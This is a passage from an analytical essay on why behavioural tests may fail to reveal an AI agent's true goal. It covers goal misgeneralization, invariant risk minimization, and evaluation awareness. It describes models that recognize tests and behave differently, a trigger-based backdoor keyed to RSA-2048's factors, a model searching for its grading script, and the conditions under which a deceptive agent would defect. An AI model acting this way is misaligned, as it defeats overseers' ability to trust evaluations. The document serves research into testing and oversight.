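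Kangaroo is ambiguous for another reason. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points, so agents stay on the bottom floor and punch. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The drop is not clear evidence that the agent learned a wrong goal, because the reward itself favoured punching. PPO agents trained without monkeys or coconuts also scored 0 in earlier experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, so a zero in this version may only mean that the agent never learned the way up.

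Pong is the clearest case because the researchers had a specific proxy in mind before they altered the game. They also knew that agents could learn to win the altered version.

### How variety can miss a factor

Varying everything else may not expose a factor that designers cannot name, because how much variety helps depends on what varies. Even a large number of environments is no guarantee, since the CoinRun agents learned their proxy from 100,000 different levels.

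Suppose a model learns to predict success from two misleading features, A and B, whose correlations with success vary between environments. Success $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, and A and B are each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation of A with success is then the average of $A\times Y$, and likewise for B, so the two correlations add up to the average of $(A+B)\times Y$.

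| Environment | A with success | B with success | A + B with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

(The last column is an average product, not a correlation, so it can exceed 1.)

A training method that rejects any feature whose connection with success changes between environments will reject both A and B after two environments, but it may accept their sum. If the second environment is exactly the first with A and B swapped, nothing about the sum changes. A model that relies on the sum therefore appears to have found a stable law, but the relationship does not hold in the third environment.

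Three environments are enough to rule out every weighted sum $aA+bB$. For the sum to have the same value in the first two, $0.8a+0.9b$ must equal $0.9a+0.8b$, so $a=b$. For it to have that value in the third as well, $1.6a$ must equal $1.7a$, so both weights are zero.

If a feature C correlates with success at 0.85 in all three environments, comparing them gives no reason to reject it. Adding a thousand more environments wouldn't either, if the correlation stayed the same. The opponent's paddle in Pong was such a feature. Blüml and colleagues' agents trained on 200 million frames of each game, and the opponent in Pong followed the ball by the same rule throughout.

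### Counting environments against misleading features

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of the example. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training a model on data from several environments, such as different hospitals. It looks for a representation of the data for which the same classifier is best in every environment. This is meant to leave only features whose connection with the answer is the same everywhere.

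In the model, each case has a label of $+1$ or $-1$, some reliable features, and $d_e$ misleading ones whose connection with the label varies. If the number of training environments, $E$, is greater than $d_e$, the ideal IRM solution uses only the reliable features and works in every possible environment. If $E\le d_e$, the best solution by IRM's own standard relies on misleading features. With 100 misleading features, designers need at least 101 training environments.

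The proof of the second half generalizes the sum of A and B. Let the vector $\mu_e$ record how strongly each misleading feature is tied to the label in environment $e$, and let $\sigma_e^2$ be the amount of noise there. The task is to find a list of weights $p$ and a nonzero number $\tilde\mu$ such that

$$p^{\top}\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

This gives $E$ equations for $d_e$ unknown weights, so a solution exists if there are at least as many weights as equations and the $\mu_e$ are linearly independent. The best classifier then gives the weighted combination the same importance, $2\tilde\mu$, in every environment, so the combination passes IRM's test. Adding it to the reliable features also makes the model more accurate on the training data, so training favors a model that uses it.

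The theorem assumes unlimited data from each environment, features with normally distributed noise, and data that are a linear mixture of the features. Each case must also be labeled with the environment it came from. The theorem concerns prediction rather than goals, but it is relevant to agents because many different accounts of what earns reward can fit the same set of training environments.

The number of environments required also depends on the method and its assumptions. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) gives one method that needs $d_e+1$ environments under the same model, and another that needs only a fixed number however many misleading features there are. The second method uses how the features vary together as well as their averages. A later extension, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), needs $\lceil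 d_e/k\rceil+1$ environments for problems with $k$ classes of answer, so ten classes would cut the number for 100 misleading features from 101 to 11. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) aims for a number that grows only with the logarithm of $d_e$, under different assumptions about the noise.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies a small problem with one reliable and one misleading feature, in which any two environments contain enough information to identify the reliable one. The practical version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) still relied on the misleading feature, even more than ordinary training did. Adding any number of environments from a certain range did not change this. So even when designers have the environments they need, their training method can fail to benefit from them.

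Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that the counting rule fails when the data are a non-linear function of the features. They construct a predictor that matches the ideal one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, but relies on misleading features for nearly every input from an environment sufficiently unlike the training environments. If the misleading correlations are reversed there, almost all its answers are wrong. IRM's objective would hardly penalize this predictor, though they do not show that training would find it. Avoiding the problem would take training environments that roughly cover the whole range of possible environments.

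None of the methods that need fewer environments can reject feature C. Their guarantees require the misleading features to vary, and so does the guarantee by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which excludes certain "degenerate" sets of environments. Such sets have probability zero if the connection strengths are drawn at random from a continuous range. But designers vary only the factors they have thought of, so other factors often stay constant. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) adds that environments can vary a great deal overall while some combinations of misleading features hardly vary.

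### Searching without knowing what to look for

A computer search for the missing factor can only try changes that someone has given it a way to make. Suppose a version of Pong has six adjustable settings, such as ball speed and paddle size, with ten values each. Testing all million combinations won't show whether an agent relies on the opponent's paddle if the opponent follows the ball in every one.

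Lists of settings tend to grow after a discovery. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast reimplementation of the Atari games, offers ten modifications of Pong, including a lazy enemy, an enemy that moves at random and a score that stays at zero. The fixed score may matter more than it seems, because agents do look at the score. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked agents as they learned a custom version of Pong and found that they attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, and later to the paddles. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a trained Pong player that constantly checks the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle, although it needs neither to win. As the importance maps showed, attention alone doesn't prove that an agent depends on the score, but a tester can check by fixing the score at zero.

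The reply is stronger if the search manipulates the game's memory directly instead of varying factors that people have thought of. An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory, each with 256 possible values, so there are 32,768 ways to hold one byte constant. Playing 30 games for each would take just under a million games, which is feasible. Some of those settings should hold the opponent's paddle still and expose the proxy, even if nobody had considered the opponent.

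The search would also find thousands of settings that lower the score because they break the game. To separate these from the interesting ones, the researchers could train a new agent on each altered game and see whether it can win. Blüml and colleagues needed about four to six hours to train most of their PPO agents, so they would have time to do this for a shortlist but hardly for every setting.

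Outside a game console, testers have no complete list of factors to try, as they would with the console's bytes. A simulated hospital contains only the quantities its programmers put in. If they left out the way nurses reword a drug order before entering it, no search of the simulator will vary that factor.

Language models can write changes that are not on any list. *PlayTrain* (2026) uses them to generate new versions of simple games by changing numerical settings, structure or appearance. A model asked for a hundred unusual versions of Pong might well produce one in which the opponent stands still. This is an advance over a fixed list because it allows any change the model can generate and program correctly. But the model was trained largely on what people have written, so it may miss the same factors that people do, and a large number of proposals does not show that it has covered the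 important ones.

### Estimating what is still missing

Blüml and colleagues believe that an agent trained only on an original game is probably aligned with the game's goal if it can handle enough variations. They also warn that agents may overfit a popular set of variations, which would make the set less useful as a test. Researchers already use HackAtari's variations as a standard test. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, evaluates agents from 13 Atari games on them. To judge whether the variations are enough, one would need to know how many important factors they leave out.

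Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams could likewise search independently for factors that change an agent's behaviour. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ factors, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one team finds 20 factors, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 25. The teams have found 23 different factors, so about two remain. If only three are on both lists, the estimated total is 100 and the teams have found 32, so about 68 remain.

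If independent searches found mostly the same factors, and further searching found few new ones, that would be evidence that few factors remain to be found. Researchers could also train agents with known proxy goals and see how many of these goals a team finds without being told what they are. Failures in deployment would also be informative if investigators recorded how often the cause was a factor that no test had varied.

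None of the Atari studies above reports an estimate of this kind. They show that particular factors matter, but not how many others do. Such an estimate would be too low if some factors are hard for everyone to think of, because both teams would miss the same ones. For example, two teams testing Pong agents in 2020 might have found the same factors, such as ball speed and screen colours, and concluded that there were no others.

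## Proxies that depend on whether the situation is a test

Testing for the proxy in Pong became easy once someone thought of stopping the opponent's paddle. Testers already know that an agent's behavior might depend on whether it is being tested, but they can't remove that factor. The agent might pursue the intended goal in tests and a different goal in real use, and any situation testers set up to observe the difference is itself a test. At most, they can hide from the agent that it is being tested.

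Testers can sometimes catch such a proxy by hiding the signs of a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the standard laboratory emissions test and fully ran the pollution controls only during that test. Researchers found the excess emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the signs of a laboratory were missing. AI agents are harder to catch this way because language models have become fairly good at spotting tests, and giving an untrusted agent its full powers for even a day may do far more harm than driving a polluting car.

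### Recognizing a test and acting on it

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model can have this ability without acting on it. A model's behaviour can also depend on signs of a test without the model recognizing that it is in one, if training happened to link those signs to the behaviour.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with three simulated agents that must get past lava to reach a goal. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the safe bridge. In deployment, the lava is just as deadly, but the guardrails appear only half the time. One agent avoids the lava either way. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The third has the objective of taking as few steps as possible. It uses the bridge when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut through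 the lava.

In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the shortcut-taker 0.008%. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the shortcut-taker 48.381%.

The agent that gets lost without guardrails depends on them by accident. Santos-Grueiro calls the shortcut-taker's dependence strategic because the agent serves its goal by changing its behaviour, although it only follows a fixed rule about the density of guardrails and does not reason about tests. The two kinds of dependence need different remedies, but testers cannot distinguish them if every test includes guardrails. Removing the cue can expose an accidental dependence, whereas an agent that actively looks for signs of a test can switch to another cue.

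### A cue that testers cannot produce

Guardrails are easy to remove, but other cues are extremely hard to produce. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the guarded diamond, described an agent that behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and badly from then on. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose factors nobody has made public. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly, but finding the pair is far beyond known methods on existing computers.

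Testers could try inputs for centuries without finding the factors. Knowing exactly how the agent works would not help them, because they would still have to factor the number. If someone factors it years later and posts the answer online, the agent may read it and start to misbehave. An environment that separates the proxy from the intended goal therefore exists, but the designers can't build it.

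The example is meant to show that even a very clever search for inputs can miss the bad behaviour, though nobody expects training to produce this particular agent. Testers with access to the agent's internals could instead change it so that the check always succeeds. But they would first have to find the check, and a network could contain it in a scrambled form.

More ordinary cues pose a similar problem. An agent might behave well until it reads news from a year after its release. Before release, testers can only invent that news, and a well-informed model may notice inconsistencies in it. They can test with real news a year later, but by then the deployed copies will be reading it too.

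Such an agent can treat every doubtful situation as a test and wait for one reliable sign of deployment, so it doesn't need to be good at recognizing tests.

### Tests have to be safe

Testers who don't trust an agent have to limit the harm it can do, but a useful deployment has to give it some power to affect the world. Researchers call this difference the *safe-to-dangerous shift*. A perceptive agent could take the power to do harm as a sign that it is in deployment. Withholding a power during a test can leave the agent with no opportunity to act on its proxy, and can also reveal that it is being tested.

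Suppose an agent that handles a company's payments is tested with a simulated bank. Before it does anything wrong, the agent could check whether it is in a test by paying a supplier for an order and seeing whether the goods arrive. Testers can simulate the delivery too, and then the supplier's emails, website and other customers, but each addition takes work and may contain a mistake. In deployment all of these are real, so nobody has to simulate them.

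The shift also makes evaluation awareness harder to measure. Before deploying an agent, researchers want to know whether it can tell tests from deployment, but they can't yet observe what it does in deployment. They could build a mock test and a mock deployment and see whether the agent tells them apart. Both have to be safe, though, so the agent may correctly classify both as tests. Its failure to distinguish them is reassuring only if they are easier to tell apart than a real test and real deployment. To establish that, the researchers would need to know what cues deployment will contain.

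This problem is worse in some situations than in others. A request for a recipe gives a chatbot no more power in deployment than in a test. An agent can use the danger of a situation to tell deployment from a test only when it could do serious harm, but those are the situations testers most need to know about. Current agents also misjudge whether a situation is a test. In AISI's experiments, Mythos 5 mistook real targets for simulated ones.

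### A theorem about passed tests

Santos-Grueiro states the general problem as a theorem. Let $\mathcal H_E$ be the finite set of histories that a set of tests $E$ can produce, where a history lists what the agent observed and did at each step. A hypothesis $\theta$ about the agent's alignment specifies how the agent would behave in every possible history, including those outside the tests. The agent also receives a signal $z$, such as the guardrails, and takes action $a$ after history $h$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)$. The agent is evaluation-aware if its actions depend on a signal that carries any information about the tests. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if no other hypothesis predicts the same distribution of test results.

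The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluators see the agent's behaviour only in $\mathcal H_E$.
- The possible hypotheses include agents whose behaviour depends on $z$.
- Two different hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, agree about behaviour in $\mathcal H_E$ and disagree elsewhere.

It follows that no behavioural test in $E$ can distinguish $\theta$ from $\theta'$. The proof works out how probable a test history $h$ of $t$ steps is. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the evaluators show the agent what it sees at step $i$, and let $p_i^{\theta}(z)$ be the probability that the agent then acts as the history records, if it has received signal $z$. Multiplying these over all the steps and averaging over the signals that occur in tests gives

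$$P_\theta(h)=\mathbb E_{z}\left[\,\prod_{i=1}^{t} q_i\;p_i^{\theta}(z)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the same for $\theta$ and $\theta'$, because the two agents act alike in every test history and under every signal that occurs in the tests. Repeating the tests therefore doesn't help to tell the two agents apart.

The third assumption almost states the conclusion, and the proof doesn't need the second. A CoinRun agent has no notion of a test, yet "get the coin" and "move right" satisfy the first and third assumptions if every test level has the coin against the right-hand wall. The theorem also applies to a pocket calculator, which could in principle add correctly in every sum that anyone has tried and wrongly in some other. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this, calling the result conditional and noting that such hypotheses exist simply because testing is finite.

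So the theorem leaves open how likely a trained model is to be the bad one of the pair, and evaluation awareness affects how well tests can answer that. After a thousand correct sums, we can reasonably trust a calculator with the next one, because nothing in its design singles out the sums that nobody tried. But if an agent reacts to signs of a test, its behaviour changes in exactly the cases that nobody tested, so a thousand passes are weaker evidence that it will behave well outside tests.

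Santos-Grueiro also derives a more useful result, a limit on how much the agent's behaviour can change. Suppose that test and deployment are equally likely, and let $I(Z;\mathbf R)$ be the information that the agent's observations carry about which of the two it is in. Let $V$ be the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any set of actions. Then

$$V\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;\mathbf R)}.$$

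If the observations reveal for certain whether the situation is a test, they carry about 0.69 nats (a unit of information), and the limit is above 1, which rules out nothing. If they carry only 0.01 nats, the limit is 0.14. Making tests resemble deployment therefore restricts an evaluation-aware agent, as long as the resemblance covers everything the agent observes, including the mix of tasks.

But this limit applies to average behaviour, which a rare cue barely affects. Suppose one real input in 10,000 contains a sure sign of deployment, no test input does, and everything else looks the same. The observations then carry only about 0.000035 nats of information, so $V$ can be at most 0.8%. The agent could still misbehave every time the sign appears, or about 100 times in a million inputs. The agent that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 is an extreme case.

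To show that evaluation-dependent policies can exist in a real language model, Santos-Grueiro trained a small model to give one harmless label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was in ordinary use. On new questions, the model gave the intended label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded these statements without changing their meaning, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of cases and neither label in two thirds.

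The training examples directly taught the model to switch, so they show that a small model can learn to do this, but not that it would when nobody is trying to teach it. Santos-Grueiro therefore goes too far in taking the ease of this training as evidence against the hope that ordinary training disfavours such policies. This model's dependence was also shallow, and a tester who varied the wording would have noticed it.

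### How well models recognize tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They showed each model a transcript and asked up to five questions about it, such as whether its purpose was to get a task done or to measure performance. If $v_k$ is 1 when the answer to question $k$ points to a test and 0 otherwise, the transcript's score is

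$$P(\text{eval})=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k .$$

An *AUROC* summarizes each model's scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest tested model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

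Li and colleagues found two ways such measurements mislead. One is using the same questions for every model, since questions that work well for one model can work badly for another. A fixed set understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, so the researchers chose the questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the transcripts.

The other is the identity of the model that took part in the real conversations. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's transcripts and found that this identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A benchmark that drew its real conversations mostly from that model would therefore make tests look easier to recognize. Their correction adjusts the scores within groups of similar transcripts, but it gives the adjusted score a weight of only 10%, because some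 groups are small. (The range from 0.76 to 0.89 is from before this correction.)

An AUROC of 0.89 leaves room for many errors, but that is only somewhat reassuring to testers because AUROC is another average. A model that recognized 1% of real conversations with certainty and guessed about everything else would have an AUROC of 0.505, barely better than chance. If it misbehaved only in that 1%, it would never misbehave in a test.

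The transcripts also differ in format. Most of the test transcripts are short questions and answers, while many of the real ones are long coding sessions, so a model can score well by knowing what exam questions look like. A model's judgement about whether a conversation is a test can also depend on what it is asked. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never pointed to a test when Li and colleagues asked about the motive behind the conversation, but it did so more than 89% of the time when they asked about its origin.

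Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognize a test when someone asks is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, but a model that planned to behave differently in tests would have a reason to hide how well it can spot them.

### Recognition that models do not mention

Many reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so evaluators can look for remarks such as "this could be a test". In a talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. During a single reinforcement-learning run of an experimental model, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Late in the run, the model also regularly searched its files for the script that would grade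 it.

The rise does not seem to be one laboratory's mistake. The researchers also filtered an early stage of another, shorter training run to remove every example that mentioned a test, and the rate still rose. But rates depend heavily on the test. Li and colleagues cite an earlier Apollo report in which the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs on some tests.

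Hobbhahn points out that once a model mentions the test in 20% of cases, evaluators have to wonder whether it also recognized the test in the other 80%. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for such recognition in six open models' *activations*, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. They averaged the difference in activations over the pairs to get a direction in the space of activations, then measured how far other prompts lay along it. In each of the six models, this measure separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

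The models rarely put this into words. Heidari and colleagues sampled 3,000 answers from each model to questions from an honesty benchmark and used another model to check them for signs of evaluation awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained none. The activations also did not predict which answers would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for directions chosen at random.

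The benchmark questions differ from the users' messages in topic, style and length, so the activations may partly reflect what an exam question looks like. The 16 pairs were matched in topic and style, however, which makes it less likely that the direction reflects only these differences. The AUROC also comes from the best of many layers. In one model, Nemotron, only the earliest layers separated the two sets when the researchers used the activations at the end of the prompt. The results therefore do not show silent recognition in 93.9% of cases, but they do suggest that a model's silence is poor evidence that it mistook a test for real use.

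This problem has already affected a real evaluation. Apollo Research received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to test before its release in 2026. Heidari and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model), that Apollo declined to assess the model's alignment. The model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo considered the results unreliable and did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo's point was that good behaviour in those tests would have been weak evidence about the model's alignment. Its decision is not evidence that the model was misaligned.

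### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognizes a test may behave as it would have anyway. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes.

Hobbhahn describes an experiment of this kind by Apollo and OpenAI. A model took covert actions more often when the researchers deleted the passages where it reasoned about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such passages from other transcripts into reasoning that had lacked them. Similarly, when Anthropic suppressed activations associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

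So recognising a test does affect behaviour in at least some models. The effect in the editing experiment was clear but partial. Hobbhahn suggests that the models may have several goals, only some of which concern the test, or that deleting the words that express recognition may not remove it. Inserted text might also influence a model as any other hint would. The experiment therefore gives more evidence about recognition that a model states than about recognition it does not state.

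A model may instead behave worse when it thinks a situation isn't real, because it expects no consequences. Tests could then overstate how badly it behaves in real use, but it would still be dangerous in deployment whenever it mistook deployment for a test.

Suppose, though, that an agent behaves well in tests because it fears detection. It is unsure whether it is in a test and puts the probability of deployment at $p$. Misbehaving gains it $g$ in deployment and costs it $\ell$ in a test. Misbehaviour is then worth the risk only if

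$$p\,g>(1-p)\,\ell,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

If an agent would lose 99 times as much by being detected as it could gain by misbehaving, it misbehaves only when it is more than 99% sure that it is in deployment. It passes every test where it is less sure than that, so its doubt does not expose it. After release, the doubt helps prevent misbehavior, because the agent also behaves well in any real situation that it thinks might be a test. Realistic tests and regular checks on deployed models can prolong the doubt until the agent meets a cue that removes it.

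### Tests drawn from real use

Testers can use real conversations instead of inventing realistic ones. Li and colleagues describe a method, developed by OpenAI, that takes a conversation a user had with an earlier model, removes that model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Testers then check the replacement for bad behaviour. The user never sees it, so a harmful reply cannot hurt them. OpenAI reported that models could barely tell these tests from actual use.

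For a chatbot, this avoids much of the safe-to-dangerous shift. The new model receives almost exactly the input it would receive in deployment, because everything that would make the situation dangerous happens after it replies.

The match is imperfect because an older model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation. However many they replaced, the choice of original model still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed. A new model might notice that the earlier replies are not in its own style, but this is weak evidence of a test because users also continue old conversations after a company upgrades its model.

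Past conversations cover only what people have already asked, and people give a more capable model different work. These conversations also contain no news from after the new model's release. Outside researchers usually have to use public collections of chats, which may differ from what any one company's users write.

The method works less well for agents that act over many steps. Suppose the new model takes over an old task and sends an email where the earlier model edited a file. The records contain no reply to that email. The testers have to make one up or let the agent actually send the email, so they must again choose between a simulation that the agent might recognize and a test that might do harm.

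## What passed tests show about untested environments

A passed test is evidence that an agent has the intended goal only if an agent with a different goal would have been less likely to pass. This limits *behavioural probing*, the practice of inferring what an agent pursues only from what it does in chosen environments. Probing cannot detect an *inseparable proxy*, a proxy goal that would lead to different behaviour from the intended goal in some possible environment, but in none that the designers can build, run safely and score.

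The argument against relying on probing has four premises:

1. Inseparable proxies exist.
2. Training could produce an agent that pursues one.
3. In deployment, the agent will meet a situation where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions.
4. The agent will be competent enough in that situation to pursue the proxy.

If all four are true, an agent can pass every test its designers can run and later work skilfully toward the wrong goal.

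### Green emeralds and grue ones

The proof that inseparable proxies exist is so easy that it establishes very little. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to make a similar point. An object is grue if it is green and someone has examined it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody has examined it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". These two hypotheses differ on the color of the emeralds that nobody will have examined before that date.

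For any agent, however well its designers trained and tested it, anyone can construct a proxy goal that fits its behavior in every test as well as the intended goal does. For example, a robot lawnmower might have the goal "mow the lawn in every environment the designers can build, and flatten the flower beds everywhere else". No test can distinguish this goal from "mow the lawn", because the two differ only in environments the designers can't build.

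So does everything else that people learn from experience. Engineers who drive heavy lorries over a new bridge cannot rule out that steel holds lorries up only while engineers are watching. If the mere existence of a rival hypothesis were a reason to distrust tests of AI agents, it would be an equally good reason to stay off bridges. (The theorem of Santos-Grueiro on evaluation-aware agents has the same limitation.)

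*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts Mitchell's 1980 argument that consistency with the training examples is never enough to choose between generalizations. He called any other basis for preferring one generalization to another a "bias". A learning system without bias could not generalize at all. What an agent does in a new situation therefore always depends partly on its *inductive bias*, and the argument against probing depends mainly on whether that bias could favour an inseparable proxy.

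### From "could" to "probably"

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution used in training. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that differs badly from it on other distributions. They prove that a training procedure that may output any agent optimal on the training distributions may then output an agent that pursues the wrong goal on the others.

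One of their examples is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. A model that predicts whether the code is correct and one that predicts what the engineer would say fit these labels equally well, so training cannot separate them, as with the two reporters for the guarded diamond.

The result shows only that the wrong agent is possible, because it assumes a training procedure that favors no capable agent over another, and real procedures have biases. Friedl and colleagues get a stronger result for an evaluator who makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. In that case, every agent that is optimal for the training reward simulates the evaluator, as the human simulator did in the vault example.

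According to a *counting argument*, training will probably produce a wrong goal, because the intended goal is only one of a great many that fit the training data. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly discuss "schemers", AI systems that pretend to share their designers' aims while planning to escape control, but their objection applies to proxy goals in general.

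In one experiment, a neural network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums, and an enormous number of functions fit the 992 examples. The share of those functions that would get even half of the other sums right is too small to compute with standard software. Networks trained this way do learn to generalize, which they would almost certainly fail to do if training picked one of those functions at random.

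Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so limits on what they can represent don't fully explain why they generalize. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such functions by training networks with an extra reward for doing badly on data outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoided these solutions, even though many of them lay close to a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new cases right.

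This is a good reply to an argument that rests on a bare count, but it does not show that training favours the intended goal over a proxy. The new sums were of the same kind as the training sums. The CoinRun agents also coped well with new levels of a familiar kind, then ran past the coin when it was moved. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that training performance also predicts performance on fairly different data. This evidence is reassuring about typical changes, but less so about a change that breaks the one link that made a proxy work.

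The direct evidence that training selects proxies comes only from proxies that tests can reveal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization as one way that AI models become misaligned, and its example is the CoinRun agent. Researchers know about that agent's proxy because they could build an environment that revealed it. Before deployment, they cannot collect similar examples of proxies that no test environment can tell apart from the intended goal, so any estimate of how often training produces such proxies has to extrapolate from the ones that tests can catch.

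### Getting to the divergence, and coping there

The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where all the small black dots are flies, both aims feed the frog equally well, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope disagree, arguing that selection and training only have to produce the right behaviour in the situations a frog or an AI system is likely to meet. If it behaves correctly in those situations, they argue, it has the right aim in every sense that matters in practice.

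Passed tests are evidence about the situations a system is likely to meet, as long as those situations stay similar to the tested ones. But which situations it is likely to meet depends on how widely people use it. If the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different actions in one use in a million, a system with ten million independent uses will almost certainly reach such a case. The harm then depends on what the system can do at that moment. A slightly wrong translation does little harm, while a wrong payment may be impossible to reverse.

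An agent in a very unfamiliar situation may also just stop working, as Langosco and colleagues expect of agents trained without enough variety. Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect the system to pick a silly plan, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Someone who takes the classifier's score to be the system's real goal might instead expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. The cleaning plan would be bad for patients, but it would hardly be the skilful pursuit of a hidden goal.

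The argument against probing contains a tension. Two goals are more likely to diverge in situations that differ more from training, but there is also less reason to expect the agent to be competent there. The danger is greatest when a small change makes the goals diverge but leaves the agent's skills intact, as when someone moves a coin or gives a dishonest guard the combination to a safe.

Competence can also extend further than training required. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs. The agents' choices were mostly consistent, although they had never earned a reward for choosing consistently between such pairs. The researchers gave each object a single score, like a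 chess rating, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs they had held back. The mazes were of a familiar kind, so this does not show that an agent would cope somewhere entirely new.

### Ten passed tests

Suppose that before running ten tests, the designers assign a probability of 0.70 to the agent having the intended goal, 0.20 to it having a separable proxy and 0.10 to it having an inseparable proxy. An agent with the intended goal or the inseparable proxy always passes. An agent with the separable proxy fails each test half the time, independently of the others, so it passes all ten with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand.

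To update, they multiply each starting probability by the chance of the observed passes and rescale the results to add up to 1. After $n$ passes, for example, the probability of the intended goal is

$$P(\text{intended}\mid n\text{ passes})=\frac{0.70}{0.70+0.20\times0.5^{\,n}+0.10}.$$

| Tests passed | Intended goal | Separable proxy | Inseparable proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
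| 1 | 0.778 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.848 | 0.030 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.875 | 0.0002 | 0.125 |

The tests were worth running because they cut the probability of a wrong goal from 0.30 to about 0.125. But the last few added almost nothing. The tenth pass raised the probability of the intended goal by about 0.0002, and further passes can never raise it above 0.875.

The inseparable proxy also became more probable, from 0.10 to 0.125. The passes did not favour it over the intended goal. They eliminated a rival of both, and the two remaining hypotheses shared its probability in proportion to what they already had. Their ratio was 7 to 1 at the start, and it is still 7 to 1 after ten tests or ten thousand:

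$$\frac{P(\text{intended}\mid n\text{ passes})}{P(\text{inseparable}\mid n\text{ passes})}=\frac{0.70\times1^n}{0.10\times1^n}=7.$$

The starting probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the inseparable proxy had started at 0.001 and the intended goal still at 0.70, enough passes would raise the probability of the intended goal to about 0.9986. A designer who started the inseparable proxy at zero would end up certain of the intended goal, but only because they had assumed that the proxy was impossible.

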